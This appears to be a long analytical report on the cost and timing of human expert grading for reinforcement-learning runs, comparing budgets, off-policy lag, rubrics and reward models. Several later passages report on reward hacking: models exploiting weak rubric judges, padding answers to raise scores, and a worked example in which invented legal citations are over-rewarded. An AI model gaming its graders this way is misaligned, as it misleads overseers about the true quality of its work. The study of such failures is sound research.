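| Short answer with a rubric | 2, 5, 10 | $11 million | $89 million | $355 million | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Long argument, checked throughout | 10, 20, 60 | $53 million | $355 million | $2.1 billion | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Research plan or deliverable | 20, 55, 120 | $106 million | $976 million | $4.3 billion | 3.0 | 1.0 |

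The middle bill for short answers equals the base case because it covers half as many minutes at twice the price per minute. It doesn't include writing the rubrics, which would cost $44 to $110 per question for medical and legal projects through an agency. At those rates, rubrics for 80,000 to 208,000 questions would add between $3.5 million and $23 million.

The base case underestimates the cost of grading anything longer than a short answer. A $100 million budget would pay experts to grade every rollout in R1-Zero's run if the rollouts were short medical answers, but only about 28 percent of them if they were 4,000-word arguments, and a tenth if they were professional deliverables.

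### Which inputs matter most

The number of rollouts and the budget can move the gap further than anything about the experts.

| Input | Range | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100,000 to $100 million | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Rollouts in one run | 107,520 to 15.2 million | 141 | 2.1 |
| Minutes, all kinds of work | 2 to 120 | 60 | 1.8 |
| Trial runs as well as the final one | 1 to 10 times the final run | 10 | 1.0 |
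| Full price of an expert hour | $60 to $400 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Minutes, long arguments only | 10 to 60 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Graders per rollout | 1 to 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

Much of this is a matter of choice rather than uncertainty. A developer knows its budget, decides what kind of work to train on, and can cap the number of rollouts. For a run of 5.3 million long arguments, the two main unknowns are how many minutes each argument takes to grade and what graders charge for their time, and they matter about equally. Better evidence on grading times would therefore help about as much as a firm quote from an agency.

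Adding the two ranges gives 1.6 orders of magnitude, but that assumes the slowest graders are also the most expensive. If time and price vary independently, a rougher but fairer method is to square each deviation from the middle estimate, add the squares and take the square root. The likely cost is then about $90 million to $1.3 billion, a range of 1.2 orders of magnitude. However, hard questions may well need both more time and more senior graders, which would make the true range wider.

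### The bill next to the cost of computing

*DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of R1-Zero's computing at $202,000. Expert grading would cost about 440 times as much in the base case and about 1,760 times as much in the middle estimate for long arguments. The computing behind each rollout cost 3.8 cents, which at $100 an hour would pay an expert for 1.4 seconds, long enough to read about five words.

This ratio describes how the cost of a run would divide between people and machines. If both costs rise in proportion to the number of rollouts, a run of 100,000 has the same ratio of 440, but its grading costs only $1.7 million. Whether a developer can pay depends on the gap, which compares the bill with the money that developer has.

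The ratio of grading cost to computing cost can also fall sharply while the grading cost stays the same. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected that a single attempt at an advanced task would soon use 500,000 tokens. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, the customer price for output from xAI's Grok 4, so one attempt would cost $7.50. A base-case judgment costs only 2.2 times as much, but 5.3 million judgments would still cost $89 million, in addition to $40 million for computing.

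(Erdil and colleagues, whose company sells training tasks, arrive at $480 of computing per task in each run by assuming 64 attempts, as they say DeepSeek-R1 used. It used 16, which would make the cost $120.)

The ratio also depends on what the human labour is for. At the $100 per question that Zhu and Kang assumed, writing R1-Zero's questions would cost $8 million to $21 million, or 40 to 103 times the cost of its computing. The ratio for grading is higher, at 440, because an expert must grade every attempt at each question.

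*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) extends such comparisons to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, estimating what it would have cost to pay people to produce their training text. Its argument is about what developers ought to pay, since most of the writers received nothing. A high ratio of labour costs to computing costs shows that human work is valuable relative to machine time, but it is an obstacle only when the developer has to buy that work.

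### Could a frontier laboratory simply pay?

Anthropic could have afforded an $89 million grading bill in 2025. It spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure that year, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The grading bill would have been 0.7 percent of those expenses. It would have been an even smaller share in 2026. Tom's Hardware's estimate for the first half of that year implies that Anthropic spent at least $89 million every three days on computing for training, research and internal use.

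According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks Epoch AI's estimates, the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces and software in which models practise tasks. Grading one run at the base price would cost 9 percent of $1 billion.

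The workforce exists too, at least in total. The agency Mercor sold $250 million of services in its latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. 茄子 reports that two-thirds of sales go to contractors, and Mercor advertises average pay of just over $95 an hour. If both figures held that month, contractors worked up to 1.75 million hours. Grading R1-Zero's rollouts would take about half that many hours in the base case.

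The richest developers could therefore afford expert grading at this scale, but nearly everyone else could not. Barber and Denain found that contracts for environments and tasks are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and even a $9 million contract would cover only a tenth of the base-case bill. For the richest developers, the case against expert grading has to rest on repeated runs, longer tasks, a shortage of specialists or better uses of the money.

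#### Repeated runs

If experts also graded the trial runs, the cost would be 4 to 10 times higher, based on Denain and Wu's estimates. The base case would rise to between $355 million and $890 million, and the middle estimate for long arguments to between $1.4 billion and $3.5 billion. The range for long arguments is 12 to 30 percent of what Anthropic spends in a year on computing for research and training.

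A sensible developer could choose the learning rate and batch size in tr runs on mathematics problems, which a program can score, and use experts only for the final run. Settings that work for mathematics may not work for law, so experts would still have to grade some trials. Repeated runs probably multiply the grading bill by 2 or 3 rather than 10, and a leading laboratory could still afford that for short answers.

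#### Longer tasks

Erdil and colleagues reported in 2025 that advanced training tasks already averaged around 100,000 tokens per attempt, about 19 times the length of DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a guess of about a million tokens per attempt for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Each attempt yields a single pass-or-fail result.

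An expert who reads 238 words a minute would need 5 hours and 15 minutes for 100,000 tokens and more than 52 hours for a million. At $200 an hour, grading an attempt would cost $1,050 at the shorter length and $10,500 at the longer. Grading a run as large as R1-Zero's would cost $5.6 billion at 100,000 tokens per attempt, nearly as much as half a year of Anthropic's computing for research and training. At a million tokens per attempt it would cost $56 billion, more than any developer could afford.

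Few experts would read all of that, though. When the product is a website or a contract, the grader can look at the finished work and ignore most of the record of how the model made it. At 55 minutes per website and $200 an hour, experts could grade all 107,520 sessions in Chi and colleagues' run for about $20 million. Long tasks also cost more to generate, so a run is likely to contain fewer of them. Task length makes expert grading unaffordable only when the expert must check the working as well as the result, for example to make sure that an agent didn't cheat.

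Hard tasks add a separate cost. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees accept tasks that a model solves as rarely as once in 64 or 128 attempts. In the base case, grading 128 attempts to find one success costs $2,133. At a pass rate of 2.5 percent, two-thirds of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, so the model learns nothing from an expert's pass/fail grades on them.

#### Scarce specialists

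For some kinds of expertise, the main limit is the number of hours experts have available. The earlier estimate for American pediatric surgeons was 28,600 spare hours a year. Grading a run of R1-Zero's size at 10 minutes per answer would take 31 years of those hours. That is a gap of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and more money would do little to close it. For mathematicians who can judge proofs in one narrow specialty, with 13,900 hours a year and 20 minutes per proof, the gap is 2.1 orders of magnitude.

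This is a decisive objection to a large run in a single narrow field. It matters much less for a run that covers medicine as a whole. If pediatric surgery made up 1 percent of the questions, it would need only about 8,900 hours. A specialised run of 100,000 rollouts would also fit within a year of the surgeons' time, though the mathematicians would need about two and a half years. In the larger professions, finding people is apparently the easy part: one founder told Barber and Denain that managing the experts and checking their work was much harder. (Whether any of these people could return their grades quickly enough is a separate problem.)

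#### Better uses of the same money

A laboratory that can afford $89 million for expert grading could instead buy the computing for 440 more runs at R1-Zero's prices, but more computing is of little use without something to score the answers. The stronger alternative is to pay experts to build automatic graders.

Barber and Denain report a usual price of $200 to $2,000 for a training task complete with its grader, which may be a set of tests or a language model applying a rubric. Hand-grading costs $16.67 per attempt, so it becomes more expensive than buying a complete task after 12 to 120 attempts. R1-Zero averaged between 26 and 67 attempts per question, so hand-grading would cost $427 to $1,109 per question, which is within the price range for a complete task. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts current practice at hundreds to thousands of attempts per task.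 At 1,000 attempts, experts would cost $16,667 per task.

The developer can also use the task again in the next run, and the supplier can sell it to other laboratories. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a task costs 4 or 5 times as much with exclusive rights. A grade for one model's answer has no similar resale market, and in ordinary GRPO it loses most of its value once further training has changed the model.

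For open-ended work, an AI judge is the obvious substitute. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares two automatic ways to score a run of 300 steps with 32,768 samples each, or 9.8 million in all:

| Method | Cost of scoring 9.8 million samples | Expert bill divided by this cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, base case | $164 million | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, search fees only | $344,064 | 476 |
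| Reward from interpretability (reading a model's internal signals) | $3,818 | about 43,000 |

The Gemini figure is an underestimate because it leaves out the cost of running the model itself and assumes that no extra samples are needed to replace tied groups. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, experts would still cost 48 times as much. The project did use people to spot-check over 500 random examples, which is about $8,300 of work at the base rate.

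Experts could also spend their time showing the model how to do the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses timings from Patwardhan and colleagues' study to put review at 27 percent of the time an expert needs to do a professional task from scratch. At that rate, an expert could complete the task more than four times in the hours needed to grade a group of 16 rollouts. If each review session covered two deliverables, at 55 minutes per deliverable, the expert could still complete the task twice. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, laboratories already pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples, rubrics and explanations of their reasoning.

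These alternatives are a stronger reason not to grade by hand than the price is, because they apply even to a developer that could afford it. But they work only if the automatic grader is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues' experimental grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. However, no model was being trained in a way that could teach it to exploit the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to such exploitation is the most important quality of a training environment and takes many rounds of revision to achieve.

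If every affordable substitute failed on some valuable kind of work, paying experts the base-case $89 million might be reasonable. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a skill that raised it by 1 percent would bring in $163 million in that period. Before the costs of serving the extra customers, that would cover the base case but less than half of the $355 million for grading long arguments.

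## Whether expert judgments could arrive in time

A developer with $89 million for base-case grading would still have to wait for the grades. R1-Zero trained in 650 rounds, and the scores from each round changed the model that wrote the next round's answers, so experts can't grade all 5.3 million answers at the same time.

### Eighteen minutes per round

The 650 rounds took 198 hours, or 18.3 minutes each. In that time DeepSeek's machines sampled 8,192 answers, scored them and made 16 updates. In the base case, the scoring alone would take

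8,192 × 10/60 = 1,365 expert hours

About 4,500 experts would have to grade at once to do that much work in 18.3 minutes. Training ran around the clock for more than eight days, so with eight-hour shifts the developer would need about 13,400 people. Together they would work 753,000 hours a week, three times the estimated total for all of Mercor's contractors.

Even grading each round in 18.3 minutes wouldn't match R1-Zero's pace, because sampling and updating already take that long. If grading starts only when sampling ends, each round takes about 37 minutes and the run takes 396 hours.

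A team of 200 experts is easier to imagine. They would need 6.8 hours per round and 4,437 hours for the run, which is 555 eight-hour days, or more than two working years. Other kinds of work change the figures in proportion:

| Minutes per judgment | Experts needed to grade a round in 18.3 minutes | Hours per round with 200 experts | Eight-hour days for the run with 200 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
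| 5 (short answer with a rubric) | 2,200 | 3.4 | 277 |
| 10 (base case) | 4,500 | 6.8 | 555 |
| 20 (long argument) | impossible | 13.7 | 1,109 |
| 55 (professional deliverable) | impossible | 37.5 | 3,051 |

The last two kinds of work can't fit into 18.3 minutes because a single judgment takes longer than that.

GRPO sets a stricter limit. It compares the answers within a group, so the same person should grade all 16, which takes 160 minutes in the base case. A round has only 512 groups, so it can use at most 512 experts. With one grader per group, grading all 650 rounds takes at least 650 × 160 minutes, or 217 eight-hour days, whatever the budget. Splitting each group between graders would be faster but less consistent.

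### Too few judgments, or judgments too late

These delays combine two problems, low throughput and high latency. Throughput is the number of judgments experts can deliver in a day, and latency is the time between an answer and its grade. Too little throughput leaves some answers ungraded. Even when every answer is graded, too much latency holds up training or makes the grades less valuable. Hiring more experts always raises throughput, but it stops reducing latency once each expert has only one answer or group to grade.

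Latency matters outside training too. If an AI agent needs a person's approval before a risky action, a slow reviewer leaves it waiting.

Throughput sets a budget of human time for each answer. If 200 experts have 60 working days to grade R1-Zero's rollouts, they can spend

200 × 60 × 8 × 60 / 5,324,800 ≈ 1.1 minutes per answer

A $10 million budget at the full price of $200 an hour allows even less time, about 34 seconds per opinion. In a minute, a lawyer might notice that an opinion cites no cases, but probably not that it misreads the case it relies on. Given several days, the same lawyer could find almost any flaw in a single opinion, but no developer can pay for several days on each of 5.3 million. The developer therefore has to ask, for each kind of work, whether experts can find the important flaws in the minutes available.

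### What the machines do while they wait

At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero's 512 GPUs cost $1,024 an hour. With 200 experts, each round would use $312 of computing and then leave the GPUs idle for almost seven hours, costing about $7,000. If the developer kept renting them through nights and weekends, rent over the 555 working days would total about $19 million. That is about 95 times the cost of R1-Zero's computing, but only a fifth of the grading bill.

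DeepSeek had a mild version of this problem, because running tests on code is slow. *DeepSeek-R1* says the company's software overlaps this scoring with sampling to hide the delay. Experts could also start grading the first answers before the rest are finished, but this would save at most 18 of the 410 minutes that 200 people need for a round.

Giving the machines other work would save more. DeepSeek's software already moves each model out of GPU memory when its part of the round ends, so another job could use that memory. Even if every switch wasted an hour, 650 switches would cost only $666,000. But the other job can't depend on the same experts. Filling the idle time with similar expert-graded runs would take about 22 more runs, each with its own 200 graders, which would bring the total back to roughly 4,500 people.

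### Learning from an older model's answers

The developer could also keep training while the experts work. Updates would then use answers from an earlier version of the model. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) explain that training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it produced in its current state, and off-policy when the answers came from a different version. The lag is the number of updates between the version that wrote an answer and the version that learns from it. R1-Zero's training was already slightly off-policy, since the last of the 16 updates in each round used answers 15 updates old.

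A late grade is still valid, since a wrong proof stays wrong. But by the time it arrives, the model may no longer be likely to write that proof, so discouraging it teaches the model little.

GRPO partly corrects for this by dividing each token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that wrote it. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. With the usual limits, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a bad answer stops contributing once it falls below 0.8. As the lag grows, more tokens cross these limits, so the model learns from less of the text that the experts were paid to grade.

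*COPC* (2026) points out a second problem that this correction doesn't fix. The score also reflects how the older model finished the answer. An opening step that led the older model to a wrong result might lead the current model to a right one, but the old score still counts against that step.

Long lags can also make training collapse. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that varied how many updates passed before the answer-writing copy of the model received new weights. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that interval. An interval ten times as long therefore requires about a tenth of the learning rate, and the model may need many more updates to learn as much. If each of those updates uses freshly graded answers, the delay also increases the number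 of judgments. The experiments used GRPO without extra corrections for old data, so better methods may avoid some of the additional updates and judgments.

### Eight updates, in minutes

Developers accept some lag even with automatic scoring, because answers vary in length and a strictly on-policy run leaves machines idle until the longest answer is finished. In the ScaleRL recipe, one set of GPUs generates answers continuously while another trains on them. The first set receives new weights after every update, even partway through an answer, and training pauses if it gets more than a set number of updates ahead. Khatri and colleagues found that limits of four and eight updates worked equally well, and best among the settings they tried.

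Their usual runs used 80 GPUs and took about 1,500 GPU-hours for the first 1,000 steps, or 67.5 seconds per step. Eight steps took nine minutes, slightly less than one base-case judgment takes. The largest run was slower. If it also used 80 GPUs, each step took about 10 minutes and eight steps took 81 minutes. An expert could easily grade one answer in that time, but keeping up with the run would still require about 2,000 experts.

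R1-Zero was updated every 68.5 seconds, nearly the same pace as the smaller runs. The table shows how far training would advance while the experts were grading if it never waited for them.

| Time between an answer and its grade | Updates made in that time |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes (one base-case judgment) | 9 |
| 55 minutes (one professional deliverable) | 48 |
| 160 minutes (one expert grades a group of 16) | 140 |
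| 24 hours (grades come back the next day) | 1,261 |

The developer can also slow training to match the graders. With 200 experts, R1-Zero would receive enough grades for one update every 25.6 minutes, so a lag of eight updates would give the experts 3.4 hours to return their grades. The lag would let them grade while the machines sample, but this would save at most 198 hours out of about 4,600. With 4,500 experts, the same overlap would halve the run, from 396 hours to 198.

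### Lags of hundreds of updates

Studies from 2026 tested much longer lags, with mixed results. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing older answers slowed the first 400 training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. But *COPC* corrects the scores as well as the token weights, and its gains persisted at a lag of 64 updates. At R1-Zero's full pace, that lag would be long enough for a 55-minute judgment.

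Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained five models on mathematics for 4,096 updates each and compared sampling new answers every 4 updates with sampling them every 1,024. The second schedule needs four batches of answers instead of 1,024. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model | New answers every 4 updates | Every 1,024, ordinary GRPO | Every 1,024, modified GRPO |
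|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

Ordinary GRPO lost 4 to 9 percentage points with the longer lag. The modified version recovered the loss on every model except Qwen3-Base-8B, where it stayed about 2 points behind. The modified version lets the update use tokens whose probability has changed a lot, but it drops a below-average answer if even one of its tokens has become extremely unlikely under the current model. Tian and colleagues found that without dropping these answers, training improved at first and then collapsed. Dropping them would waste some expert work, since they would already have been graded.

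Ritter and colleagues replaced GRPO's objective altogether. For each answer, their method aims for

β × ln(new probability / old probability) = score − baseline

The baseline is computed from the whole group's scores, and β controls how much a score above or below it changes an answer's target probability. With β = 1, an answer that scores 0.5 above the baseline should become e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as it was under the model that wrote it. Because the target is relative to that model, the method doesn't need answers from the current version.

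In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on programming problems using only two batches of its own answers. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, trained on them for about 400 updates, then wrote new answers to 4,000 of the problems and trained on those. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which started from the same model and trained for 650 steps, with 1,024 new answers at each step. The two batches held about 200,000 answers. At 10 minutes per answer, 200 experts could grade them in 21 working days, with one break for retraining.

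The starting model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment doesn't show that two batches could take a raw base model as far as R1-Zero. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) describes a variant of the method that is more stable at larger lags and less sensitive to the exact choice of β than the original.

### One batch, graded in advance

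Under the simplest schedule, experts could grade a single batch of rollouts over several months, and training would begin when they had finished. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues that such offline training is a strong and more stable alternative to repeated sampling, but concedes that the best examples in the batch generally limit what the model can learn.

Direct comparisons favour at least a few fresh batches. Tian and colleagues kept the number of updates at 4,096 and found an average accuracy of 45.7 percent with one batch, 46.1 with two, 48.0 with four and 47.3 with eight.

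*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) is closer to the work experts would grade, because it also covers tasks whose answers a program can't check. It used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on a single fixed batch of answers worked much worse than sampling new answers continuously, but sampling a new batch occasionally worked nearly as well as continuous sampling.

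If four batches were enough for a run of R1-Zero's size, each would hold 1.3 million answers. The total work would still be 887,000 expert hours, but one person could grade each group, nobody would need to work at night, and the run would stop for retraining only between batches. About 1,850 full-time experts could finish in 60 working days. Together they would work 74,000 hours a week, a little under a third of the estimated total for Mercor's contractors. Under the 650-round schedule, with one grader per group, only 512 of those experts could work at once, and the grading would take 217 days.

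This schedule would be risky for a model as large as R1-Zero. The experiments with hundreds of updates between batches used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and programs graded the models' mathematics and coding answers. R1-Zero's learning rate was also six times ScaleRL's, and by Song and colleagues' rule a higher rate allows less delay. Before paying experts to grade the first 1.3 million answers, a developer could try the schedule on problems that a program can grade.

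## Getting by with fewer expert judgments

In the base case, grading all of R1-Zero's rollouts costs about 9 times a $10 million budget and nearly 900 times a $100,000 one. To fit either budget, a developer would have to cut the experts' paid time by the same factor. Experts could write instructions that a machine applies to every answer, or grade a sample from which a machine learns to grade the rest. The developer could also try to learn more from each judgment.

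### One rubric per question

Experts can write one answer key or rubric per question and use it to grade every attempt at that question. Before accounting for writing time, this cuts the number of expert judgments by a factor equal to the number of rollouts per question. For R1-Zero that factor is 25.6, based on DeepSeek's figure of 1.6 passes through the questions, with 16 rollouts per question in each pass. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues generated 15.2 million rollouts on about 52,000 questions, or 291 per question. With the smaller batches of their usual runs, the same number of steps would have produced 109 per question.

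Writing a rubric takes longer than grading one answer, so the real saving is

rollouts per question × minutes to grade an answer / minutes to write the rubric

The clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* averaged 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, including time spent reading the case and comparing sample notes. If grading an answer takes 10 minutes, rubrics cut expert time by a factor of 25.6 × 10 / 17.7, or about 14, for R1-Zero and by a factor of 164 for the ScaleRL run (1.2 and 2.2 orders of magnitude). Rubrics for 208,000 questions would cost $6.1 million at the base rate, which fits a $10 million budget but not a $1 million one. If R1-Zero used only 80,000 questions, the rubrics would cost $2.4 million.

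A rubric saves no expert time if it takes too long to write. The limit on writing time is 256 minutes per question at 25.6 rollouts per question, and more than 48 hours at 291. Writing a reference answer takes about as long as grading seven rollouts, based on the GDPval timings.

Some of the writing time goes into checking that a machine can apply the rubric. Each clinician picked the best and worst of several AI-written notes on a patient, then wrote a rubric, which a language model used to score each note three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest, and just over half passed. *PRBench* used people for this check. Its experts wrote true-or-false criteria, each covering one point and weighted from −10 to 10, and a second expert agreed with 93.9 percent of them.

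### Do experts need to write the rubrics?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, as the judge. In one version, the reward was the weight of the criteria an answer met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, a legal opinion that missed only the important one would score 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. In the version that worked best, the judge saw all the criteria together and gave a single mark out of ten.

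They also compared different sources of rubrics on the medical benchmark HealthBench, training on 3,500 of its questions and testing on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had when scoring training answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

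The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a machine wrote from a reference answer. Experts may therefore need to supply only a good answer, which a language model can turn into grading criteria. Training a model to imitate expert answers, without reinforcement learning, reached only 20.4 percent, which is evidence against paying experts just for answers to imitate.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* also favours machine-written rubrics, which cost about 2 cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. In the later tests, their rankings of notes agreed with clinicians' rankings about as well as clinicians' rankings agreed with each other. However, most of those notes scored so close to the maximum that even the clinicians' rankings agreed less than in earlier tests, and nobody was training a model against the rubrics.

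A rubric's flaws matter more in training, because the model is rewarded for any answer that the judge overrates. The HealthBench comparison might not reveal this problem, since GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the test scores.

### What models learn from rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a training judge's decisions with those of three stronger models. For each 25-step stretch of training, they measured the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that all three stronger models rejected. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge for medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

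The weaker judge also made training less effective. The HealthBench score of the model trained with it peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of its run. In a third of all the errors, a criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only one, so *PRBench*'s rule of one requirement per criterion should help.

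A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out, though. On medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by 1.07 points for completeness but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

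The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something and only 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted material, so the model could raise its score by writing more. The training rubrics came from an automated collection. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, penalties and similar checks carry 22.5 percent of the weight, so experts may be most useful for listing what an answer should not do. But nobody can list every way an answer can be wrong, so experts would still need to read some complete answers during training.

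Some methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit without using more expert time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks rubrics for defects and repairs them before training starts.

### One rubric for every question

The saving would be far larger if a single rubric could cover a whole task. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their marks, then condensed the explanations into four criteria. A language model used these criteria to grade every rollout. One pass through the 79,000 training questions, with eight rewrites of each, produces 632,000 rollouts, or about 6,300 per expert judgment. That saving, 3.8 orders of magnitude, would close every gap in the base case.

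But the queries in this experiment were much easier to grade than legal opinions. A query is one line long, and the same four qualities matter every time. The questions came from a public collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers, and part of the reward came from automatically checking whether the search had found a passage containing the answer. The 1.7-billion-parameter model performed at most about 7 percent better than when it was trained with simpler rewards. In medicine and science, Gunjal and colleagues found that a single generic rubric worked worse than a separate rubric for each question.

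### Why a reward model needs fresh grades

With a reward model, experts grade only a sample of answers and don't have to write down every criterion. But training too long against the reward model leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse by the experts' own standards. DeepSeek kept R1's preference training short for this reason.

Suppose 1 percent of a model's legal opinions rely on convincing but invented cases. The reward model gives these opinions 9 out of 10 and an expert would give them 3, while both would give every other opinion 6. If training doubles the odds of such an opinion ten times, their share grows from 1 to 91 percent. The reward model's average score rises from 6.0 to 8.7, but the expert's average falls from 6.0 to 3.3.

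A sample of 100 opinions from the original model would contain about one with invented cases, which is too few to teach the reward model much. A sample of the same size taken at the end of training would contain about 91. The most useful grades are therefore for answers the model learns to write during training, which experts can't grade in advance. Waiting until the end to collect grades is also risky, because over-optimisation is hard to reverse.

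### Ye and Benton's experiments

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measures how many expert grades this approach saves. Ye and Benton used a strong language model as the expert, so they could grade every rollout in one run and compare the result with runs that used fewer grades.

In the first task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote 1,000-word short stories on 500 suggested topics, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read about 300 proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment for each. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans. In both tasks, the expert wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100, and the reward model was a copy of the small model that did the writing.

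Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. It raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum and measured how much of each the cheaper methods achieved.

The first method changed only the reward model's instructions:

1. The small model writes new answers, and the expert grades them.
2. A strong language model reads ten graded examples and writes a rubric. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the three rubrics that best reproduce the expert's relative scores become the reward.
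3. The small model trains for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades about 100 new answers. If the average has fallen significantly, the process returns to the first step, and otherwise training continues.

Writing a rubric took only ten expert grades, but choosing among the rubrics took 800 for stories and 960 for plans. Most of the expert's work was choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation.

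The second method fine-tuned the reward model to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and the expert graded more answers every few hundred steps. In the version for stories that needed the least expert grading, the expert graded 3,000 answers at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps.

| Reward | Share of the gain, stories | Share of the gain, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
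| Small model with revised rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned reward model, fewest grades | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned reward model, more grades | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The revised rubrics helped with the stories, but for the plans they did no better than the expert's original instructions. Later revisions added little on either task. Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needed a few thousand grades, because fine-tuning on fewer made the story reward model less accurate than before.

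The written critiques were essential. A reward model trained on the scores alone led to over-optimisation within 200 steps, even after each new round of grades. Critiques alone worked as well as critiques with scores. Relying on critiques reduces the saving, because a person takes longer to write a critique than to give a score. If writing a critique took twice as long, as it sometimes did for the student proposals in Exposía, a tenfold saving would become fivefold.

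Another test shows why new grades are needed. Ye and Benton trained the original story model again, using the reward models from different rounds. The second- and third-round reward models produced the full gain, but the first-round reward model, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not.

### What the saving is worth

At the base price, 100,000 judgments cost $1.7 million, and a tenth as many cost $170,000. The reduced cost fits within a $1 million budget but is still 1.7 times a $100,000 one. The threefold saving for stories would cut the bill only to about $560,000. Research plans probably cost more to grade than the base case assumes. At 22.5 minutes per plan and $200 an hour, grading all 100,000 directly would cost $7.5 million, and a tenfold saving would reduce that to $750,000.

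For a longer run, the number of rollouts between rounds of grading gives a better estimate. The version for plans with the least grading made 128 rollouts per step and collected 1,500 grades every 250 steps, or one grade per 21 rollouts. At that rate, R1-Zero would need about 250,000 grades, costing $4.2 million. The version for stories with the most grading collected one grade per five rollouts, which would cost $17 million for R1-Zero. Nobody has tested whether either rate would be enough for a run of 5.3 million rollouts.

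This schedule would also greatly reduce the time training spends waiting for experts. If each answer takes 10 minutes to grade, 200 experts could grade 1,500 answers in 75 minutes, and training would pause for them only once every few hundred steps.

These savings might differ with human experts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points between attempts, but human experts also disagree with one another about what is good, and a reward model might need more grades to learn from several of them. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. More fundamentally, the small models may have learned to score well with a language-model judge in ways that would not score well with a person.

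### Models that learn to fool their judges

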